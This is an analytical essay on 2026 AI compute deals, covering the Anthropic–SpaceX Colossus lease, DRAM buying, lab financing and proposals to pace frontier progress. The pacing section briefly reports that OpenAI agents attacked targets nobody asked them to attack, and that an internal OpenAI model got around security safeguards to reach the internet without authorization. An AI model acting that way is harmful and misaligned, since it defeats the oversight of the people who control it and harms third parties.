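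*Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle* argues that Anthropic was trying to control supply, partly by securing Amazon's Trainium chips, and says no other company can buy them. But OpenAI's compute commitments also include Trainium. A cloud company with two large customers has good reason to keep both, and neither lab seems to have persuaded a supplier to drop the other.

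In April 2026 Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's next chips from 2027. By July OpenAI had raised its projected spending on computing to about $750 billion through 2030, an increase that OODA Loop (2026) attributes to new cloud agreements. OpenAI also announced a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia and would lead its design and financing, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*).

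Some projects shrank in 2026, though not obviously in response to a rival. In March, before Anthropic's April deals, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a 600-megawatt expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas. IntuitionLabs notes that their plan for another 4.5 gigawatts stayed on track.

In its late-summer contracts, Anthropic looks more like a company taking whatever compute it could find. In August it agreed to pay $10 billion over six years to Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, calls this a hedging strategy, and spreading orders across many suppliers does protect a lab if one fails. But a lab that could get everything it wanted from Amazon and Google would have little reason to depend on such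 a young company.

### Colossus and the rival as landlord

xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days to train Grok, its competitor to ChatGPT and Claude. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI three months earlier, rented the whole site to Anthropic. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Capacity that xAI had built to catch up with the leading labs was now serving one of them.

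Musk said he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2 (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). The older site's mix of chip types also made it inefficient for training Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

xAI's work achieved only 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, according to an internal memo explained by the technology site KOCPC. Commentators often misread this figure as the share of chips xAI was using. A chip can be busy all day and still score 11% if it spends most of its time waiting for data. SpaceX did have some spare capacity, though. Its prospectus described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

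The lease shows a weakness in the preemption argument. In Dixit's model, the incumbent keeps running its machines after a rival enters because leaving them idle would save nothing. But SpaceX could rent its machines out, and Anthropic was willing to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites. Using that capacity for Grok would have meant giving up the rent, so rivals had no reason to assume that SpaceX would use it against them.

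Preemption is harder with several competitors. In April OpenAI told investors that its lead in compute was an advantage over Anthropic, but a month later another competitor sold Anthropic compute that eased some of its shortage. A shortage holds a lab back only if everyone with spare machines refuses to rent to it, and a lab that badly needs compute will pay a lot to the first owner who agrees. Meta is also setting up a business to resell compute.

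SpaceX kept some power over its tenant, Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, quote Musk as saying that the short lease "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX also told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. Musk claimed a right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison presumes that Musk would be the judge of that. From early 2027, SpaceX could give notice to end the lease at a time that benefited Grok.

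So far SpaceX has expanded its deal with Anthropic instead of evicting it. The most Anthropic could pay SpaceX rose from about $45 billion in May to $84.5 billion in late September and $120.5 billion in October. In November Musk said Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, so evicting it would be expensive. But SpaceX is still training Grok at Colossus 2, where it planned to have more than a million chips running by the end of 2026.

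### Buying up what rivals need

A lab could also hurt its rivals by buying up scarce inputs, which raises the price others pay for them. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). It can benefit a firm right away, even if the competitor stays in the market, because the competitor produces less and the market price rises. A firm that instead tries to drive out a competitor by cutting its own price loses money until the competitor leaves.

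The strategy works only if it raises the competitor's costs sufficiently more than the firm's own. In the market from Dixit's example, two firms with a cost of 30 per unit each produce 30 units and earn 900. Suppose one of them buys up an input.

| Effect on costs | Buyer's cost | Rival's cost | Buyer's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Only the rival pays more | 30 | 45 | 1,225 | 400 |
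| The buyer pays a little more, the rival a lot | 36 | 45 | 961 | 484 |
| Both pay more | 45 | 45 | 625 | 625 |

In this market, the buyer gains only if its own cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. If both costs rise by 15, buying up the input leaves the buyer worse off.

On October 1, 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of DRAM (the working memory in computers), signed letters of intent to supply Stargate. OpenAI said the two companies would aim for 900,000 wafers of DRAM (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, which is up to 40% of the world's output, according to press reports.

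Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). New factories won't add much supply until 2027 or 2028. Memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. If the price of the specialized memory in those chips also rose by 90%, the total cost of the parts rose by about 23% to 31%.

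OpenAI can't be blamed for all of this, because it can't have taken anything like 40% of the world's memory off the market by early 2026. The letters were not orders, and 900,000 wafers a month is far more than OpenAI could have used. If a wafer yields one terabyte of finished memory, which is a round guess, a month's supply would be enough for about 3.1 million of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. At 1,400 watts apiece, those chips would draw about 4.4 gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. About seven months of deliveries would supply enough memory for the 30 gigawatts OpenAI wants by 2030, or about fourteen months if the rest of each server needs as much memory as the chips do.

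Prices had also started rising before October. Matsuoka describes the three main manufacturers moving most of their production toward AI and server memory. They would have done this for Nvidia's and Google's customers even if OpenAI had signed nothing. OpenAI's letters could still have frightened other buyers into ordering early. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had asked the memory maker Micron in October for as much as it could deliver, at any price. The four companies may have been reacting to OpenAI or to the shortage itself. We would need their orders from just before and just after October 1 to tell which.

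Even if the letters pushed prices up, OpenAI probably didn't benefit, because it rents a lot of Nvidia systems and Nvidia's memory costs affect what all its customers pay. Matsuoka considers Stargate the largest concentration of memory bought at or near peak prices. Unless OpenAI secured an undisclosed low price, OpenAI belongs closer to the last row of the table than the second.

Companies that already owned machines gained. Matsuoka estimates that a newcomer buying chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to serve a model as a company that has recovered the cost of its older chips and pays only to run them. This difference would discourage start-ups from building their own data centers, but it has little effect on Google or Meta. It also made Colossus 1 more valuable to rent out.

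### Whether Anthropic could still find money and machines

Lenders financed Anthropic's building program even after OpenAI had signed its largest contracts, which suggests that those contracts had not used up the capital or capacity available to AI labs. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found almost $50 billion of debt connected to the program, which Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

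About $34.5 billion of this is debt that Apollo and Blackstone arranged for Google's chips. Broadcom has promised to cover losses on all of that debt except the $4.5 billion of B notes, whose holders rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips. Those holders get 8.5% interest, while most of the protected lenders get 5.75%.

That gap of 2.75 percentage points suggests how much lenders worried about Anthropic. On the $24 billion that pays 5.75%, it would add $660 million a year in interest. Epoch treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get repaid first. Borrowing at the higher rate would have been expensive for Anthropic but still affordable.

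The remaining $15.2 billion is for five data center sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack will lease the sites and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to absorb part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. This promise helps a competitor expand, but Google also sells the chips that go into the buildings and evidently considered those sales more important.

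Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. But Anthropic is only one lab, and it went on to grow faster than almost anyone expected. The same lenders might have treated a lab without Broadcom and Google behind it very differently. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, concluded instead that capital, not compute, is the main bottleneck. Those companies have to borrow heavily to build, and they usually have weaker credit than Google.

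Both accounts could be right about different borrowers. One of the companies under the most strain is OpenAI's supplier Oracle, which spent $55.7 billion on capital projects in its last fiscal year and expects to spend up to $95 billion in this one. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to just above junk. OpenAI's enormous order seems to have put more pressure on Oracle than on OpenAI's competitors.

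Anthropic had more trouble getting computing capacity than money. Amodei attributed its shortage in early 2026 to a forecasting error. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Even without competing buyers, the market couldn't have supplied that much extra capacity overnight. By September, Anthropic had nevertheless signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months, according to Parekh. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a lab with enough money can outbid other users. OpenAI's purchases may have raised the price Anthropic paid and delayed some deliveries, but they didn't stop it from buying compute.

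### Following a rival or following demand

If demand for AI rose across the industry, labs would sign compute contracts at around the same time even if they ignored each other. Anthropic's deals fit this explanation well. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* says the company "scrambled" because demand for its coding and office tools took it by surprise.

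Anthropic's revenue and compute plans both grew faster than OpenAI's, and neither company's compute plans grew faster than its revenue. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose about sevenfold. Its compute plans rose a little less than threefold, from $180 billion to deals worth up to $517 billion, although the second figure covers a longer period. OpenAI's revenue rate grew by about 60% between February and July, from $25 billion to $40 billion, and it raised its compute plans by 25% or 43%, depending on which July figure is right.

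This is only a rough test, because labs buy compute for the customers they expect in several years. A better test would compare orders with each lab's own revenue forecasts. If a lab's orders jumped after a competitor signed a contract, but its forecast hadn't changed, that would be good evidence of a response. Outsiders have seen only fragments of these forecasts. In its July presentation, OpenAI raised its planned compute spending but expected to burn about $27 billion less cash by 2030 than it had projected in May. That could mean OpenAI expected more revenue, but Stan thinks much of the difference came from partners financing more of the construction.

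An executive naming a competitor's contract as the reason for their own would be more direct evidence. OpenAI's April memo comes fairly close, since it compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity year by year. But OpenAI wrote it for investors and presented its larger capacity as a reason to back the company, not as a reaction to anything Anthropic had signed. In its February funding announcement, OpenAI said leadership would go to whoever "can scale infrastructure fast enough to meet demand", which refers to both competition and customer demand. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that the company had to make "hard decisions on what models we actually train", and a lab that short of compute would buy more even if it had no competitors.

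xAI is the best candidate for building because of rivals. It put up one of the world's largest AI data centers before it had enough users to need it, and unlike OpenAI and Anthropic it ended up with capacity to spare. That is what capacity ordered ahead of demand should look like, although Musk may simply have been too optimistic about Grok.

Internal documents could settle the question for the other labs, as DuPont's planning memos nearly did for titanium dioxide. OpenAI probably has some useful ones already, since its spending on computing has caused tension between Sam Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar, according to OODA Loop. A record of those arguments might show whether Altman defended the contracts by citing customer demand or competition from Anthropic.

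## Whether the contracts tie a lab to ever larger models

How a lab uses the machines it orders matters more for safety than why it ordered them. A minimum-spend contract obliges the lab to pay, so it eventually has to earn the money. It can do that by running its existing models for more customers, so the contract does not necessarily require it to keep training more capable ones. Critics of the contracts often argue that it does, which would make it very hard for the lab to slow down.

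The terms Anthropic has disclosed mostly concern sums, capacity and dates. The closest thing to a reward for growth is the funding from Google and Amazon that depends on revenue targets and compute milestones. Anthropic could in principle reach those without a better model. So the contracts tie a lab to frontier scaling only indirectly, if it can't earn enough any other way.

### What the compute does now

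Anthropic told investors that it directs "a single, fungible pool" of compute among research, model development, customers and internal use. In the same filing, it warned that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs (both quoted in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). For example, a site built for training might serve customers inefficiently. Such a mismatch doesn't seem to be a fatal problem, since Colossus 1 was a poor fit for training Grok and Anthropic still paid a lot to rent it.

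Most of Anthropic's compute doesn't serve customers. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving them in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The research figure probably includes more than compute, because Anthropic's total compute spending for the half-year was only $8.945 billion. Serving customers accounted for about 27% of that total, so Anthropic could double the compute it offers them without buying more and still have almost half left for other uses.

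Very little of the rest seems to go into the final training of the models Anthropic releases. In December 2026 its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the year's Claude models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a lab might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on research computing and infrastructure in six months.

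A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, passed 10²⁶. But even a run ten times as large would cost about $1.4 billion by the same arithmetic, so a lab doesn't need hundreds of billions of dollars of compute to train one larger model. It uses most of its research compute for other work, such as testing new methods and generating data, which can make models more capable without making them larger. A rule against very large training runs might therefore do little to slow a lab down. Relatedly, backslashN worries that international agreements might fail to catch dangerous training if it needs so little compute.

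### Dividing compute that a lab has already secured

Gan models a lab that already has its compute and only decides how to divide it. A share x goes to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers, and the three add up to 1. If K is the lab's total compute, its models improve at this pace in the main scenario:

pace = φ × √(xK)

Here φ is how productive the research is, which rises as the lab's models get better at helping with it. As in Gan's model of three racing labs, K doubles every six months whatever the lab decides, as it might if contracts fixed deliveries years ahead.

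At what Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The table applies the same formula to smaller research shares.

| Share for capability research | Pace compared with full speed | Time until the lab has as much research compute as at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | – |
| 25% | 71% | 6 months |
| 15% | 55% | about 10 months |
| 5% | 32% | about 20 months |

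A lab could therefore slow down a great deal without breaking a contract. However, if it cuts capability research to a fixed share of its compute, contracts for growing capacity gradually undo the cut. After about ten months at 15%, the lab would have as much compute for capability research as it once had at 50%. It would have to keep lowering the share to stop that compute from growing.

Gan mainly asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. If it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But in Gan's model, slower capability research also means that people spend longer exposed to AI models that are already dangerous, and that customers wait longer for the lab to finish the research and give them the compute.

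The main scenario again assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If a regulator lets the lab give customers 11.5% less service than they would otherwise get during the period of rapid progress, and the lab moves that compute into safety research, mostly early on, the chance falls to 51%. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than another percentage point. With a starting risk of 25%, the same policy reduces the risk to 14%.

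The answer changes for a lab that spends more than about 64% of its compute on research. Capability research then becomes the better place to cut, partly because each cut causes less delay. Gan puts one frontier lab above that threshold because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, a figure that matches Anthropic's accounts. But that 73% also includes safety research and the lab's own everyday use of its models. If those account for more than nine percentage points, the lab falls below the threshold.

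Gan counts the services customers lose but not the bills a lab owes its suppliers. A lab that owes these bills has another reason to take compute from research first, because customers pay for what they use and research earns nothing right away.

### A 15% cap on capability research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a specific shift of this kind. They work with the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used. From January 2027, AI companies would use at most 15% of their compute for capability research and the rest to serve customers, work on safety and watch for misuse. They estimate roughly that this would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

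They illustrate the shift with an imaginary company, whose capability research drops to 20% instead of 15%.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company is imaginary, but its starting finances are fairly close to those in Anthropic's accounts. The cap also avoids a serious problem with limiting total compute, which could leave labs paying for machines they had promised not to use. Under the cap, a lab can still take delivery of everything it ordered.

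If compute keeps doubling every six months, a lab that cut capability research from 66% to 15% of its compute would need almost 13 months to get back to its original amount of research compute. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible, though the delay in progress could be shorter if researchers found ways to do more with each chip.

Outsiders would need to know how a lab uses its compute, which they can't learn from its contracts. Under the proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. On the proposal's website, Larsen and Dean also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company had not classed as capability research.

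Larsen and Dean admit that the basic version wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat. The company could, for example, do capability research on someone else's machines or label the research as something else. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, which is a large error for such a tight cap.

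It is hard to define which work counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. Under that rule, a lab couldn't satisfy the cap by moving compute to safety or to customers. They propose narrower exceptions, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress.

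Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any single detail of their plan, and they think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China.

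Other proposals would also leave the contracts unchanged. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests moving compute and talent toward serving customers and building new applications, but only once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

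### Whether customers would buy the freed compute

A lab with large bills would want customers to pay for the compute it took away from research. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months after September 2026. If it used 51% of that compute, or about $36 billion worth, to serve customers, it would need just under $2 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving them to cover the entire bill. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 for each such dollar. Anthropic could therefore cut its prices by about 70% and still pay its suppliers, as long as it sold all of the capacity meant for customers.

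Selling it all could be difficult. On the slower growth path Cape Fear Advisors projected, Anthropic would earn $81.7 billion over those twelve months. At the first half's prices, that revenue would require only about $12 billion of serving compute, so Anthropic would have to sell three times as much. How far it would have to cut prices depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

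| Elasticity of demand | Price cut needed to sell three times as much | Resulting revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | $27 billion |
| 1 | 67% | $82 billion |
| 2 | 42% | $141 billion |

If demand responded as weakly as in the first row, Anthropic would keep its prices where they were, still earn about $82 billion, and use the spare machines for safety research or leave them idle. Moving compute away from capability research shouldn't reduce revenue in the short run, because research on future models doesn't earn anything yet. Doing less capability research therefore doesn't make Anthropic's first-year bill harder to pay.

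There is some evidence of unmet demand. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded capacity, and many companies have complained about usage limits. But these customers wanted somewhat more than they were getting in 2026, and we don't know whether they would pay for three times as much.

An industry-wide cap would make the freed compute harder to sell. If Anthropic alone switched its freed compute to serving customers, it could win some from OpenAI by charging less. If all the labs did so at once, they would be trying to sell far more capacity to the same customers, and prices would fall further.

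### Why a lab finds it hard to stop improving alone

The commitments become hard to meet later, when customers can choose better models from another company. Anthropic wrote in its filing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but it expects its growth rate to decline. Its revenue must grow by more than half from the third quarter's pace just to match its average compute bill through 2030.

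A good new model can attract business quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within weeks it accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The figures are from Ramp, an expense management company, and were reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026). Fable is only one of Anthropic's models, so the 8% is not the company's whole share. Still, some investors said they were reassessing Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses.

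Anthropic has tried to make its revenue more secure by offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. The more customers accept, the longer Anthropic could fall behind its competitors and still pay its suppliers. But by June 2026, customers had promised only a small fraction of what Anthropic owes those suppliers.

Anthropic's own plans also assume rapid improvement. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that the core of the business is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is strong evidence that the company doesn't believe its current models could sustain the business. A lab with no compute contracts would face the same rivals, but the contracts make falling behind more dangerous because a lab that loses customers can't quickly cut its largest cost.

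Anthropic's shareholders have less power to demand growth than shareholders usually do. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally choose most of the directors. Investors who want faster growth can sell their shares, but they can't vote the founders out. Suppliers have more power over the company than investors do, because they can sue if it doesn't pay.

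### What the labs did after calling for a slowdown

In 2026, people at the leading labs began to argue publicly for pacing. Their companies' conduct is a rough test of how tightly the contracts bind them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Employees of frontier labs publish a statement on pacing |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress |
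| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models |
| September 19 | Reuters reports that Anthropic may release a new model to counter Astra |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next models |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it making AI safer.

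He committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Shared limits on the speed of progress would need other companies to take part, and some forms of coordination would need the government's help because of legal obstacles. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus and concluded that Anthropic wouldn't do the rest of the pacing on its own.

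A week after the essay, Reuters cited three sources who said that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic mulls releasing new AI model*, 2026). The company was also assessing the model's safety, and people inside it were debating how to balance new models against profits. In October, Palazzolo counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single month (*Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*).

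A sceptic could fairly say that the call for pacing had changed very little by then. But the sources attribute the possible release to competition with OpenAI, which would have threatened Anthropic's sales even without long contracts.

Anthropic slowed down in some ways in November. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models.

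Anthropic did all this with about $900 billion of commitments outstanding, so the contracts don't require it to train without a break. The delay probably wasted little compute, because a lab with a fungible pool can give the machines other work. The delay as announced applies to pretraining, so Anthropic could continue many of the experiments that make later models better. If every machine it doesn't use for customers had instead stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would have wasted about $6 billion at the coming year's rate of spending.

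OpenAI has commitments of a similar size but weaker finances. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The two labs with the largest compute commitments have therefore both postponed training for safety reasons, and both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

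The timing of Anthropic's share sale suggests that money may have mattered too. In September the company was preparing to sell shares, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that it might postpone the sale until after the November elections. A strong new model would have helped win over doubtful investors. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after trading began, when it had about $81 billion more in cash and could better afford to lose revenue. But it had concluded in November that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which is a good safety reason for acting then. One company's behavior over three months isn't enough to separate these explanations.

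Some commentators think that calls for pacing serve the labs' own interests. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best pitch to investors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was about to sell shares. Yet within days Reuters reported doubts about Anthropic's lead. Self-interest can explain almost any call for pacing, since a leader might want a slowdown to protect its position and a lab that is behind might want one to catch up. Self-interest explains the November measures less well, because Anthropic held itself back while its rivals were free to continue.

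Amodei may simply believe what he wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and that outside pressure has forced some of its choices. Still, moving senior researchers away from capability work is a real sacrifice, and even talking about pacing can hurt a lab. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the labs' pledges worried some of their startup customers.

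Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough guide, Zhang and colleagues' estimates for OpenRouter imply that a developer with 27% of the market would drop to about 21% if it fell six weeks behind. Most of Anthropic's customers probably can't switch as easily as OpenRouter's, and Anthropic would lose less if its rivals slowed down too. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it waits much longer than that alone, it could lose a large part of its revenue while its cloud minimums stay the same.
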